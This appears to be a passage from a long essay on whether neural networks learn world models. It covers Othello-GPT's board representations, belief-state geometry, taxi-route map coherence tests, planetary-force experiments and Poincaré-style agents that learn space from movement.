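A programmer would compute the board by starting with the first four discs and applying each move in turn, flipping the discs trapped in each direction. Othello-GPT can't do this because it has only eight layers and a game can last 60 moves, so it has to compute the current board from the whole list of moves in a few steps.

In 2024, Jennifer Lin and colleagues argued that OthelloGPT tracks the board with a "bag of heuristics", a large collection of narrow rules. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (Singh, Wen and colleagues, 2025) describes one neuron that pushes the network towards marking B4, C4 and D4 as the opponent's if A4 was the last move and B4 and C4 are occupied. This rule can go wrong if, for example, D4 is empty, because the discs on B4 and C4 are then not trapped along that line. Other neurons have to correct the result.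 Neurons in later layers respond to patterns that make a particular move legal.

Singh and colleagues looked for such neurons automatically. They fitted a decision tree to each neuron to predict its activation from the answers to up to four yes-or-no questions about the board, such as whether the disc on D1 is the opponent's. In layer 5, the trees predicted 913 of the 2,048 neurons with an R-squared above 0.7. Replacing these neurons with the output of their trees hardly affected the network's moves, while removing the neurons made its moves much worse.

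They also tested how switching off neurons affects the network's predictions. For each square, they picked two patterns that make a move there legal, one along a diagonal and one along a row or column, and switched off the neurons that their trees assigned to one of them. The probability of the move fell by 0.057 on average when that pattern made it legal and by 0.031 when the other did, roughly a twofold difference. The paper's abstract gives a difference of five to ten times, which fits only when drastic drops are counted. Outside the middle of the board, the probability fell below 1 per cent of its original value in 7.7 per cent of the cases with the matching pattern and 0.8 per cent of the others. The move usually kept much of its probability even with the matching neurons off, so other parts of the network must contribute.

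Nanda and colleagues had already found signs of shortcuts. From about the middle of the game, the network often identified all the legal moves in an earlier layer than the one where the probes could read the whole board correctly. As the board fills up, a larger share of the empty squares are legal moves, so a simple cue may be enough to find them. The cues are imperfect, and Cao and colleagues found that the total probability the network gives to illegal moves rises during the game, to 7.1 per cent at move 58.

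Someone who thinks that Othello-GPT has a world model can reply that these rules are about the board. The decision trees split on which squares are mine, yours or empty, so the neurons they describe would have nothing to respond to if the network didn't represent the board. The information about a square also seems to be concentrated in the directions the probe used, because when Singh and colleagues removed those directions and trained a new linear probe, it did no better than chance. Editing the network's representation of the board also changes the predicted moves late in the game, when the shortcuts are most common. On this view, early rules compute the board and later rules use it to find legal moves.

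That reply is right about the state of the board, but it leaves open how general the rules are. A person who learns Othello learns one rule about trapping discs and applies it anywhere, whereas the network seems to have separate neurons for separate squares and directions. The network is large enough for this because there are only 960 ways for a move to be legal, counting each combination of playable square, direction and number of trapped discs that fits on the board. Given the correct board, a complete list of these patterns would identify exactly the legal moves. Such narrow rules therefore need not make the network inaccurate on this board, but none of them would apply to a ninth row.

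Local rules also explain the result that looked most impressive, the correct moves on boards that no game can reach. Each line of squares on such a board can be ordinary even though the whole board is impossible, so a rule that checks only one line would still work. The result therefore shows that the network's moves depend on the state of each square, but not that it has a general rule. The experiments with altered games support the view that the network has a unified representation of the board, because a representation that existed only as part of one game's shortcuts would not be much use for editing another game. Othello-GPT most plausibly has a unified representation of the board's state but uses separate local rules for how that state changes. A network trained on championship games represents even the state less well, since its predictions can differ between two games that have reached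 the same board.

### When the state is hidden

A list of Othello moves determines the state of the board. In most worlds the evidence is only partial, and an observer can at best work out how probable each possible state is. The list of these probabilities is called a belief state. *Beliefs in feedback* (2026) notes that researchers have arrived at this idea independently several times, in the physics of complex systems and in the study of learning by reward.

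Suppose the world has a few hidden states. At each step it produces a symbol and then moves to another state or stays where it is. Let T(x)ᵢⱼ be the probability that a world in state i produces symbol x and moves to state j. If bᵢ is the current probability of state i, then after symbol x the new probability of state j is

b′ⱼ = Σᵢ bᵢ T(x)ᵢⱼ / Σᵢ Σₖ bᵢ T(x)ᵢₖ

The numerator adds up the probabilities of all the ways of producing x and ending in state j. The denominator is the total probability of x, and dividing by it makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

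For example, suppose someone indoors listens each hour for whether a loose shutter bangs. The weather is either calm or windy. The shutter bangs in 20 per cent of calm hours and 80 per cent of windy ones, and the weather stays the same from one hour to the next 90 per cent of the time. For a bang, the four entries of T are 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18 (calm, then calm), 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02 (calm, then windy), 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08 (windy, then calm) and 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72 (windy, then windy).

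If calm and windy start out equally likely, then after one bang the top of the fraction is 0.5 × 0.18 + 0.5 × 0.08 = 0.13 for calm and 0.5 × 0.02 + 0.5 × 0.72 = 0.37 for windy. Dividing each by their total, 0.5, gives a 26 per cent chance that it is now calm and 74 per cent that it is windy. A second bang would raise the chance of wind to 84 per cent, while a quiet hour instead would lower it to 43 per cent. If the quiet hour came before the bang, the chance of wind would be 57 per cent, so the estimate depends on the order of the hours as well as the number of bangs.

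With two hidden states, a belief is a point on a line whose ends stand for certainty about each state. With three, it is a point in a triangle whose corners stand for certainty about each state. In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) trained a transformer on sequences from a process with three hidden states and three symbols. In this process, each symbol's update maps the triangle to a smaller, distorted copy of itself. Repeated updates produce copies within copies, so the possible beliefs form a fractal.

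The researchers fitted a linear map from the network's 64 activations to the correct belief for each sequence. The resulting points reproduced the fractal in fine detail, even when the map was fitted on only a fifth of the sequences and tested on the rest. The pattern emerged gradually during training. When the researchers shuffled the beliefs, so that each sequence was paired with the belief for another, the map put every point near the middle of the triangle, so the map's flexibility alone does not explain the fractal.

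In this process, however, different beliefs also imply different predictions for the next symbol, which the network has to compute anyway. Separating the two requires a process in which different beliefs can give the same next prediction. One such process repeats 0, then 1, then a random digit that is either 0 or 1. Before any digit has appeared, the next is equally likely to be 0 or 1. The same is true after "01", since a random digit comes next. But after "01" the second digit to follow is certain to be 0, while at the start the second digit could be either. A network that kept only its prediction for the next digit would lose this information.

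Shai and colleagues tested this with a process that produces two random digits and then a third that is 1 if the first two differ and 0 if they match. An observer can hold 36 different beliefs about the state of this process, many of which give the same prediction for the next digit. The distances between the points they recovered from the network matched the distances between these beliefs with an R-squared of 0.95, compared with 0.31 for the distances between next-digit predictions. The network had learned more than it needed to predict the next digit, presumably because the extra information helps with later digits. They could recover the whole arrangement only by combining the activations of all the layers.

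These worlds had only three to five hidden states, and Shai and colleagues did not test whether the network actually applies the update rule. Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025) addressed that question in *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, with a theory of how attention alters the ideal updates. Someone has also built a transformer by hand that solves the three-digit process perfectly without laying beliefs out linearly, so the linear arrangement is a finding about what training produces.

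### Walks on a grid

Belief states suggest that a network learns whatever it needs to predict the rest of the sequence. *Predictive Statistics Shape Emergent World Representations of Grid Walkers* (2026) examines this in a spatial world. A walker on a square grid takes 20 steps, each left, right, up or down. In one version it must end where it started, in another it must end at one of two points, and in a third it must return to its start despite obstacles. All complete paths that meet these constraints are equally likely. The researchers trained transformers with one or two layers to predict the next step from up to eight moves, without giving them coordinates.

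To predict the whole future, a network needs only the walker's position and the number of steps taken so far. The order of the earlier moves makes no difference. In the version where the walker returns to its starting point, let x and y be its position relative to that point and let τ be the number of steps left. The probability of each next step is

¼ (1 ± (x + y)/τ)(1 ± (x − y)/τ)

with two minus signs for a step right, two plus signs for a step left, a minus and then a plus for up, and a plus and then a minus for down. If the walker is three squares to the right of home after five steps, both fractions are 3/15 = 0.2. The next step is then left with probability ¼ × 1.2 × 1.2 = 0.36, right with probability 0.16, and up or down with probability 0.24 each.

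Predicting the next step often requires less information than predicting the whole future. A walker that is back at home after two steps and one that is back at home after four both have a 25 per cent chance of going in each direction, although they have different numbers of steps left. In the version with obstacles, the walker can go only up or down from home and from the places two squares to either side, so the probabilities for the next step are the same in all three.

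The transformers still distinguished these cases. Just after the first attention step, three numbers alone accounted for 86 to 99 per cent of the variation in the activations: x/t, y/t and the logarithm of t, where t is the number of steps taken. Later layers turned these numbers into probabilities for the next step.

The researchers also saw how the network computes these numbers. It learns a vector for each kind of move, and the vectors for left and right point in opposite directions, as do those for up and down. The attention step takes a plain average of the vectors for all the moves so far, which discards their order but keeps the displacement. For example, four moves right and one left average to 3/5 of a move right, which is x/t for a walker three squares to the right after five steps.

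Here too, a human category fits badly. The network at this stage stores x/t rather than x, the walker's position, which is the obvious thing to look for. Recovering x means multiplying by t, and a linear probe can't do that, just as it couldn't get black and white from "mine" and "yours".

Networks trained on different versions of the walk had nearly the same arrangement of activations at this stage, with similarities of 0.95 to 0.97 between most of them, but differed much more in later layers. They shared a representation of the grid but used it differently for each set of constraints, much as the Othello networks shared a representation of the board across games. The study did not test longer walks or other changes in conditions, so it is unclear how far this representation would generalize beyond the training data.

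The prediction task alone doesn't determine the geometry of a network's internal representation. The researchers also trained 60 recurrent networks, which read the moves one at a time and update a running summary after each. These predicted the next step just as well, and probes could recover the same coordinates from them, but the coordinates were mixed with other information and never formed a separate stage. The coordinates may appear so cleanly in transformers because attention can easily average over all the moves. Failing to find a clearly separate map in a recurrent network therefore wouldn't show that the network had lost track of the walker.

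## Do the learned pieces form one coherent world?

A network can hold many correct facts about places without fitting them together. Kant's claim that all places belong to one space requires more, because any two places must be spatially related, however a person came to know them. In a city, this means at least that a crossing is the same crossing whichever way a taxi reaches it, so the taxi must have the same choice of streets after any route that ends there.

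In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) prove that if a model allows exactly the legal next moves after every sequence, it also allows exactly the legal longer sequences. But a model can predict legal next moves almost perfectly without tracking the state of the game. Their example is a version of Connect 4 in which two players drop discs into seven columns until the board is full. Suppose each column holds 1,000 discs, and a model ignores all earlier moves and picks one of the seven columns at random. Its picks are all legal until a column fills up, so in more than 99 per cent of positions it can't make an illegal move.

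### Two routes to one crossing

Vafa and colleagues therefore compare which moves a model allows after different sequences. In a small town with four streets running north to south and four running east to west, the 16 crossings can be numbered by column from the west and row from the south. A taxi that starts at the south-west corner, (1, 1), reaches (2, 2) by either "east, north" or "north, east", so the same moves are possible after both routes. A model that allows "east, east" after the first route but not after the second has made a compression error, which means it has failed to treat two routes to the same place alike.

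A model can also confuse two places. The route "east, east, north" ends at (3, 2), which, like (2, 2), has streets in all four directions. A test of single turns therefore can't show whether the model has mixed them up, but a test of two turns can. Going "east, east" from (2, 2) takes the taxi to the edge of town at (4, 2), but from (3, 2) the second turn would take it off the map.

Among sequences of up to three turns, five are possible from (2, 2) but fail at their last turn from (3, 2). They are "east, east" and the four sequences that add a turn north or south before the final "east". These belong to what Vafa and colleagues call the boundary between the two states, after a theorem by John Myhill and Anil Nerode. The model has a boundary of its own, made up of the shortest sequences it allows after the first route but not the second. Two measures compare the boundaries:

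recall = (true boundary sequences that the model allows after the first route but not the second) / (all true boundary sequences)

precision = (sequences in the model's boundary that really are possible only after the first route) / (all sequences in the model's boundary)

Suppose the model allows all five sequences after the first route and rules out only "east, east" and "north, east, east" after the second. Its recall is then 2/5. If it also wrongly rules out "west" at (3, 2), its boundary has three sequences, two of them correct, so its precision is 2/3.

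When both routes end at the same crossing, the true boundary is empty, so any sequence in the model's boundary is a mistake. For each such pair of routes, the model scores 1 if its boundary is empty and 0 otherwise. The average of these scores is its compression precision.

A language model gives every turn some probability, so Vafa and colleagues count a turn as allowed if its probability is above 1 per cent. To test compression, they sample 30 continuations that the model allows after one route, since there are too many to check them all. They then check whether the model also allows every turn in those continuations after the other route.

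### Taxi routes in Manhattan

Vafa and colleagues applied these measures to transformers trained on directions through Manhattan, mapped as 4,580 crossings and 9,846 streets. Each training sequence gave a start, a destination and a list of compass directions. They generated the routes as shortest paths, as shortest paths with street lengths randomly changed to imitate traffic, and as random walks. A state in this test is a crossing paired with a destination, because a route may end only at its destination.

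| Training routes | Legal next turn | Probe finds the crossing | Compression precision | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Shortest paths | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Shortest paths with traffic | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

On the measures in the first two columns, all three trained networks appeared to have learned the map. They also gave valid directions for 96 to 99 per cent of new start and destination pairs, and the network trained on shortest paths found the true shortest path 97 per cent of the time. But for most crossings, the networks trained on shortest paths failed to treat two routes to the same crossing alike.

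The network trained on random walks could distinguish different crossings almost perfectly, but failed half the compression tests. It passed all of them when they covered only the next turn, so its inconsistencies appear only over longer continuations. A test counts as failed if the network gives even one turn in any of the 30 continuations a probability below 1 per cent, so the score of 0.50 does not mean that half its map is wrong.

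The low recall of the other two networks is harder to interpret. A network trained only on efficient routes can justifiably give a legal turn away from the destination a probability below 1 per cent. The measure then counts that turn as forbidden, although the network may have learned that the street exists.

Vafa and colleagues also drew the map implied by each network's directions. They kept the crossings in their true positions and followed the directions turn by turn. Their algorithm drew the real street if a turn matched one, and otherwise added a false street to whichever nearby crossing allowed the most of the following turns. The map for the random-walk network had streets that passed over other streets, and some that were labelled north-west but ran east. To test whether occasional errors could produce such a map, they added errors to correct directions, in the same share of routes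 as the network had got wrong. The resulting map was much closer to the real one.

*World Modeling in Transformers* (September 2026) disputes what the tangled map shows. It examined the inside of the network trained on random walks and reports a "highly faithful internal map" of Manhattan. Both findings could be right, because a map drawn from directions combines errors about the streets with errors about where the taxi is. A network that loses track of the taxi's position will give wrong turns even if its internal map is accurate. The paper therefore separates how a network represents its surroundings from how it tracks its position and how it uses both to choose a turn.

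### Forced detours

A driver with a good map should be able to recover from a closed road. Vafa and colleagues tested whether the networks could do the same by sometimes replacing a network's next turn with a random legal one as it chose a route. With no replacements, 99 per cent of the shortest-path network's routes were valid. This fell to 69 per cent when they replaced 1 per cent of turns and to 8 per cent when they replaced 10 per cent.

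The random-walk network did much better, with 97 per cent of its routes valid when half the turns were replaced and 74 per cent when three quarters were. It did worse when the replacement was always the legal turn it had rated least likely, but 51 per cent of its routes were still valid with three quarters of the turns replaced. This network failed half the compression tests, so a network evidently doesn't need a fully consistent map to cope with most detours. The random-walk network was also trained on 91 million routes, compared with 2.9 million for the shortest-path network, and those routes wandered much as a route with detours does.

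Later researchers improved consistency by changing the training objective. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) trained a network to predict its own next internal state as well as the next turn. The network reached a compression score of 0.71, the highest of the methods compared, and the map drawn from its directions was more consistent with the real one. *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026) found that predicting several turns at once also improved compression. Both results suggest that some of the incoherence comes from training networks to predict only one step ahead.

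### Othello and seating puzzles

Othello-GPT, the network from which researchers had recovered a board, came in two versions, one trained on random legal games and one on championship games. Vafa and colleagues found that the random-game version scored 0.98 on compression, while the championship version scored 0.00. They also replaced some of each version's moves with other legal ones. The random-game version still completed at least 96 per cent of its games without an illegal move at every replacement rate they tried. The championship version completed 66 per cent when they replaced 1 per cent of moves and 5 per cent when they replaced 10 per cent.

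The training games probably explain much of the difference. Strong players avoid most legal moves, so a network can predict championship games well by learning common lines of play. In random games any legal move might come next, so the network has to learn exactly which moves are legal. The taxi networks show the same pattern. Records of skilled behaviour seem poor for learning a world's structure, because skilled people encounter only a small part of that world.

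Vafa and colleagues also gave language models clues about three people in three seats. Two different sets of clues can leave the same arrangements open, and a consistent solver should then accept the same further clues after either set. GPT-4 solved every puzzle whose clues fixed the whole arrangement, but scored only 0.21 on compression, the measure of this consistency. The highest compression score was 0.53, from Qwen 1.5 with 110 billion weights. These models date from 2024 or earlier, so the scores are weak evidence about current ones, but they show that a model trained on ordinary text can solve a puzzle without consistently treating equivalent descriptions alike.

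### Learning from a few new examples

The tests so far each examine a single task. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a trained network (continued its training) on a small amount of data for a new task, then examined how it extrapolated. Many rules fit a small dataset, so the network's extrapolations reveal its inductive bias, which is its tendency towards some generalisations over others. If it has learned Othello's board, it should tend towards rules that depend on the board.

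For Othello, they gave every board a random label, 0 or 1, and fine-tuned a network on 100 labelled sequences of moves. They repeated this with 100 sets of labels. No answer is correct for a board that the network hasn't seen, but two sequences that lead to the same board should get the same answer. If m(x) is the fine-tuned network's answer for sequence x and φ(x) is the board it leads to, the two measures are

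respecting state = P(m(x) = m(x′) when φ(x) = φ(x′))

distinguishing state = 1 − P(m(x) = m(x′) when φ(x) ≠ φ(x′))

with both averaged over the sets of labels and rescaled so that 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative. A network that answered 0 every time would do perfectly on the first measure and fail the second.

A transformer trained on Othello scored about the same as an untrained one for respecting state (0.70, compared with 0.71) and worse for distinguishing states (0.62, compared with 0.84). It gave more similar answers for different boards with the same legal moves than for boards with different legal moves. Vafa and colleagues conclude that such networks group boards by what can happen next, and often recover only enough of the board to find the legal moves.

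Their own results narrow this conclusion. When they fine-tuned the networks to predict whether black or white had more discs, the transformer trained on Othello was right 96 per cent of the time, compared with 75 per cent for an untrained one. Training had given it some information about the board that helped on a new task, even if it didn't favour the board when the labels were random.

### Planets without gravity

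The best-known use of this method concerns planets. Johannes Kepler found that planets move in ellipses, which was enough to predict where they would be. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses by a force between the planet and the sun,

F = Gm₁m₂/r²

where m₁ and m₂ are their masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. His law also applies to problems that Kepler's ellipses can't solve.

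Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer on 10 million simulated solar systems, each a sequence of positions. The model predicted positions in new systems with an R-squared above 0.9999. They then fine-tuned it on 1 per cent of the true forces in our solar system and asked it to predict the rest. Its predictions were poor, and many of the predicted forces pointed the wrong way.

They also fine-tuned the network on the strength of the force in thousands of simulated systems. A program then searched for a short formula that matched the network's predictions. It found a different formula for each of five samples of systems. One was

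F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁))

which doesn't depend on distance at all. For comparison, they used a simple method that knew the true masses, positions and velocities, and guessed each force from the two most similar cases. The same search recovered Newton's law from its guesses in all five samples, so the examples were informative enough for a learner that started with the right quantities.

In a smaller test, three language models from 2025 (o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) were given the positions of a planet and ten force values, and asked for the missing values. Most of the answers were poor. But the prompt did not label the numbers as forces, so the test partly measured whether the models would guess what they were predicting.

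### Did the network have any reason to learn the law?

A light planet's orbit depends on the sun's mass and hardly at all on the planet's own mass, whereas the force between them depends on both. The network therefore couldn't have learned a planet's mass from the orbits. Vafa and colleagues partly compensated by including two true force values from each test system in the fine-tuning data. In the test on our solar system, they also rescaled each planet's forces so that the largest was 1, which cancels out the masses, and the predictions were still poor. Missing masses may explain some of the strange formulas, but they don't explain the poor predictions for our solar system.

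Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, blame two other features of the set-up. First, the network never received positions as numbers. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given each bin its own vector, initially random, so the network had to learn which bins were close together. A linear probe on the learned vectors recovered the coordinates with an R-squared of only about 0.86, and a circular orbit came out as four blurred clusters. Liu and colleagues argue that a network without accurate distances can't compute a force that depends on distance. But these vectors are only the input to later layers, which presumably held positions more precisely, because the network's predictions were so accurate.

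Their second point is more persuasive. The network could see a long stretch of each orbit, and with that much data it doesn't need forces. To see why, let r(t) be a planet's position at time t, a(t) its acceleration and Δt a short interval. Then

r(t + Δt) ≈ 2r(t) − r(t − Δt) + a(t)Δt²

A network given a hundred positions can fit an ellipse through them and continue the curve, but a network given only the last two has to compute something like the final term, which gravity determines.

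Liu and colleagues trained transformers on exact coordinates and varied how many positions the networks received as input. With two positions, a linear probe recovered the force with an R-squared of about 0.999 and the dimensions of the ellipse with about 0.9. With a hundred, the scores were about 0.9 for the force and 0.998 for the ellipse. The network given a hundred positions also predicted better, because an ellipse fitted to many points is less sensitive to errors in any one of them. Kepler's method of fitting an ellipse therefore worked better on the training task than Newton's method of calculating the force, so it's hardly surprising that a network trained on that task did not tend toward Newton's law.

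This explains the failure but does not remove it. A network can predict a world almost perfectly and still lack the quantities needed to answer a different question about it. Whether observation could ever determine the causal law behind the orbits is a separate, theoretical question.

### Does fine-tuning reveal what was there?

Fine-tuning changes the network it is meant to test. *The Observer Effect in World Models* (Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues, 2026) repeated the orbit experiment and compared fine-tuning with a linear probe that left the network's weights unchanged. On 50 test sets outside the range of the training data, the probe's predictions had a correlation of 0.91 with the true force, compared with 0.45 for a probe on the raw positions and 0.05 for the network's own predictions after full fine-tuning.

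Fine-tuning had changed the weights most in the network's deeper layers, and the neurons there tracked a planet's speed and distance less well than before. The fine-tuning data contained stars of only one mass, while the original training data had covered a wide range. Internò and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning on such narrow data overwrote what the network had learned about physics.

They also found that fine-tuning can add knowledge the original network lacked. In simulations of supernovae, none of their networks predicted the explosion well, and a probe on the unchanged networks could barely recover the explosion's energy, with correlations of about 0.2 at best. After full fine-tuning, the correlation was 0.71. Good results after fine-tuning are therefore no more reliable than bad ones as evidence of what the original network had learned.

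Still, the probe didn't find Newton's law in the network. The formula that best described its readings was 1/r² plus a remainder that depended on distance and mass, whereas Newton's law multiplies the masses and has no remainder. The readings could also correlate highly with the force without following the law, since many quantities that shrink with distance will correlate with the force.

The two teams also asked different questions. Internò and colleagues asked what information the trained network contained, while Vafa and colleagues asked whether the network would rely on that information when it learned something new. Both teams are right if a short course of training on forces destroys a network's information about distance, because the network then contained that information but did not rely on it to learn about forces.

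### Present, used and consistent

Much of this disagreement goes away if we separate three properties of information in a network. It is *present* if a simple probe can read it from the activations. It is *used* if changing it changes the output in the way it should. It is *consistent* if the network treats the same state of the world the same way, regardless of the task or the sequence that led there. A probe could read the current crossing from the taxi network trained on random walks 99 per cent of the time, so that information was present, but the network was not consistent about what could follow.

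In the experiments with fruits on a hidden grid, the models represented the grid but made little use of it until they saw worked demonstrations from other grids. According to Matsutani and colleagues, earlier work by Core Francisco Park and others had found that language models build a representation of such a grid from a random walk alone. But in 2026, Michael Lepori and others reported that open and commercial models failed to name the fruit two steps to the right.

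The demonstrations improved performance in nine models, even when they came from grids of a different shape, so the models weren't just copying a layout. With demonstrations, the middle and later layers also attended relatively more to the walk and less to the example pairs that followed it. The demonstrations also changed which part of the activations held the grid, and a probe fitted with them present failed to read the grid from activations recorded without them.

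Matsutani and colleagues suggest that demonstrations move the grid to a place where later steps of the computation can read it. They show that the move occurs together with better answers, but not that it causes them. They acknowledge that shortcuts also contribute, such as ruling out fruits that can't be the answer.

These results complicate the idea that a model has a single map. If the directions that encode a grid depend on the rest of the prompt, a model can represent the same layout in two forms, and some of its later computations may have access to only one.

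### Would people pass?

Neither study by Vafa and colleagues tested people, and there are reasons to doubt that people would do well. Few drivers could follow a list of fifty turns in their heads and then say which streets were open. People's judgments about places also conflict, as when some wrongly place Reno east of San Diego. Kepler predicted planets' positions without knowing the law of gravity, which Newton found later. So failing these tests doesn't by itself show that a system lacks what people have.

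But Kant claimed that people take every place to belong to one space, not that their beliefs about places are all consistent. This matters most when those beliefs clash. A driver who remembers a corner shop as being on two different streets concludes that she has made a mistake or that there are two shops. She doesn't conclude that the shop is on one street when she comes from the north and on another when she comes from the south.

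The taxi networks could not do anything similar, because their weights were fixed before the test. In a closer test of Kant's claim, researchers would show a network that two of its routes end at the same crossing, perhaps by fine-tuning it on a few examples or, for a language model, by saying so in the prompt. They could then check whether the network allows the same streets after both routes, including streets the correction didn't mention.

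## Can networks learn space and lasting objects from sight and movement?

The networks trained on Manhattan taxi routes learned from written directions, which always gave the compass direction of the next turn. A robot with a camera gets only images and the signals from its own motors. Its images change both when it moves and when something in front of it moves, and a single change may look the same in either case. Kant's observer of the house and the ship had a similar difficulty, but she could also move her eyes and see how that changed her view.

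### Movements that undo changes

In *Science and Hypothesis* (1902), the French mathematician Henri Poincaré argued that people get their idea of space from their ability to undo some changes in what they see by moving. If a red ball rolls a metre to the left, a person watching it can walk a metre to the left and get her original view of the ball back. If the ball turns blue, no step she takes will make it look red again. Poincaré called the first a change of position and the second a change of state. He thought people learn to tell them apart because moving can undo only changes of position. In his view, a being that could not move would have no reason to distinguish them, so it could never acquire the idea of space.

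This also explains how two different experiences can count as the same displacement. A red ball and a blue box that move from one spot to another produce different sensations throughout, but the same movement of the body would correct for either change. The correction works only if the object keeps its shape, so Poincaré concluded that there would be no geometry if nature contained no solid bodies.

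Poincaré denied Kant's claim that a person must already represent space to locate anything in it. He thought that to locate an object is to represent the movements needed to reach it, and that a person represents these movements as muscular sensations, which have nothing geometrical about them. The same muscle can move a hand in different directions depending on how the arm is bent. In his view, people learn from long habit which sensations go with movements in the same direction, and so they acquire directions and space at the same time.

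Poincaré's distinction also makes the house and the ship easier to tell apart. When the observer looks from the roof to the basement, she feels her eyes move, and she can see the roof again by moving them back up. When the ship drifts downstream, her view changes although she hasn't moved. She may still need a concept of cause to know which changes are due to her own movements, but Hume could say that she learns this from experience too.

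Kant also thought people could know the geometry of space independently of experience. Poincaré replied with an imaginary world inside a sphere of radius R. The temperature at distance r from the centre is proportional to R² − r², and the size of everything, including the inhabitants, is proportional to its temperature. A traveller from the centre is three quarters of her original size halfway to the edge, and about a fifth of it nine tenths of the way there. Her steps shrink too, so she never reaches the edge and thinks her world is infinite. Poincaré argued that creatures raised there could correct for changes in what they sense by moving, as we do, but that their movements would teach them a non-Euclidean geometry.

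### A one-dimensional agent

In *Space as an Invention of Active Agents*, Terekhov and O'Regan (2016) turned Poincaré's idea into a procedure that a program can follow. Their simplest agent has one light sensor, which a muscle slides from side to side inside the agent's body. The agent receives the sensor's reading and a signal from the muscle, but it has no built-in representation of position or of how the muscle signal relates to the sensor's position.

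Suppose the sensor can stop at positions 0 to 5 and the muscle signal is the square of the position. The agent scans a row of lights, the whole row shifts two places to the right, and the agent scans again.

| Muscle signal | 0 | 1 | 4 | 9 | 16 | 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness before the shift | 7 | 3 | 8 | 1 | 6 | 4 |
| Brightness after the shift | 5 | 2 | 7 | 3 | 8 | 1 |

If the sensor stays where the muscle signal is 1, its reading changes from 3 to 2. The agent can restore the reading of 3 by moving the sensor until the muscle signal is 9, so this movement cancels the shift. Matching the other readings gives a rule that maps muscle signals 0 to 4, 1 to 9, 4 to 16 and 9 to 25. The lights with brightness 6 and 4 have moved out of the sensor's reach.

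To see why this rule is about space, let π(x) be the muscle signal at position x and E(x) the brightness there. After a shift of d places to the right, the brightness at x is E(x − d), so the agent finds the old reading E(x) at position x + d. In terms of the muscle signal p, the rule is

φ(p) = π(π⁻¹(p) + d)

which here is (√p + 2)². The brightness E has dropped out, so any other row of lights that shifted by two places would give the same rule. The agent has found something that does not depend on what it is looking at.

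The rules also combine as distances do. The rule for a shift of one place takes 0 to 1 and 1 to 4, so applying it twice takes 0 to 4, as the rule for two places does. The agent can now use the rules to measure distance. The steps from 0 to 4 and from 9 to 25 both follow the rule for two places, so they are equally long, even though the muscle signal changes by 4 in the first and by 16 in the second.

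Terekhov and O'Regan simulated a two-dimensional agent with nine light sensors that learned 8,281 such rules from scenes of 200 random lights. The agent could use the same rule for a displaced circle, square, triangle or star. It could also distinguish its own jumps from a stretching of the scene, and recognise when a path of two to four segments had the same start and end points as a direct jump. The taxi networks often failed a test much like this comparison of paths.

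The agent starts without a concept of space, but its designers programmed it to look for matching readings and catalogue them, and gave it enough memory to do so. They also gave it a muscle for which each signal corresponds to one sensor position. Terekhov and O'Regan say that an agent with legs would need a better procedure, because the same leg movements can leave it in many different places.

A bigger gap is that this approach assumes the agent already has some sense of time. To find a rule, the agent must compare readings from before a change with readings from after it, so it needs some record of which came first. Terekhov and O'Regan write that they would like to explain in a similar way how an agent could acquire the idea of time, but have no clear idea how to do so. Kant treated space and time as a pair, but this approach explains at most how a learner that can already tell before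 from after could acquire space.

### Counting the dimensions

An agent with a complicated body could have hundreds of motor signals, and Philipona, O'Regan and Nadal (2003), in *Is There Something Out There?*, showed how it could still find out how many dimensions space has. The method is to count the independent ways in which the agent's sensory inputs can change. Let b be the number when only the body moves, e the number when only the surroundings move, and t the number when both do. If the two kinds of change had nothing in common, t would equal b + e. The number they share is

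c = b + e − t

and these shared changes are the ones that a movement of the body can cancel.

A companion paper by Philipona, O'Regan and colleagues, *Perception of the structure of the physical world using unknown multimodal sensors*, applied this to a simulated rat's head with eyes, ears and whiskers, surrounded by nine lights. The program controlling the head sent out 300 numbers and received 300, both randomly mixed so that no number corresponded to a particular muscle or sensor. It found 14 independent changes in its input from moving the body, 27 from moving the lights (three for each light) and 35 from moving both together. Moving the body and moving the lights therefore had 14 + 27 − 35 = 6 independent changes in common. Six is the correct number because a rigid body in three-dimensional space can move in three directions and turn about three axes.

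The program also found which motor commands produced these six changes. When it issued them, the head moved as a rigid whole, whereas random commands had made the eyes, eyelids and head move without coordination. The program could not yet distinguish changes in position from rotations, and it needed the lights to stay still in one stage of the experiment and the body to stay still in another.

The lights in this simulation could move but not dim. If they could all dim together, the rat could presumably cancel the change by widening its pupils, and the program would count a seventh shared change that has nothing to do with space. So whether the rat can cancel a change seems too broad a test of whether that change is spatial.

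Terekhov and O'Regan accept such a consequence. They describe an agent that lives in a world of sounds and has a single hair cell like those in the ear. The agent can change the cell's stiffness, which changes the pitch the cell responds to most. When a chord moves up by some interval, the agent can cancel the change by retuning the cell, and the same retuning works for other chords that move by the same interval. The agent therefore develops everything the one-dimensional agent does, with the musical scale as its space. To this agent, a piece of music would be somewhat like a silent film in which objects appear, move around and disappear.

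An agent can also miss dimensions of space. The two-dimensional agent could slide its sensors but not rotate them, so it would not have classified the orientation of objects as spatial. *Discovering space* (2018) concludes that an agent with limited movement would build an incomplete space. By contrast, in *Learning agent’s spatial configuration* (2018), a simulated arm carrying a retina learned a layout shaped like a plane combined with a circle, where the plane corresponds to the retina's position and the circle to the direction it points.

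Terekhov and O'Regan suggest that human space might be a similar construction, and that reality might have more dimensions than people can detect, or none. This is close to Kant's view that space belongs to the perceiver rather than to things in themselves. But their agents acquire the notion of space through experience, which Kant thought was impossible.

### A layout learned from prediction

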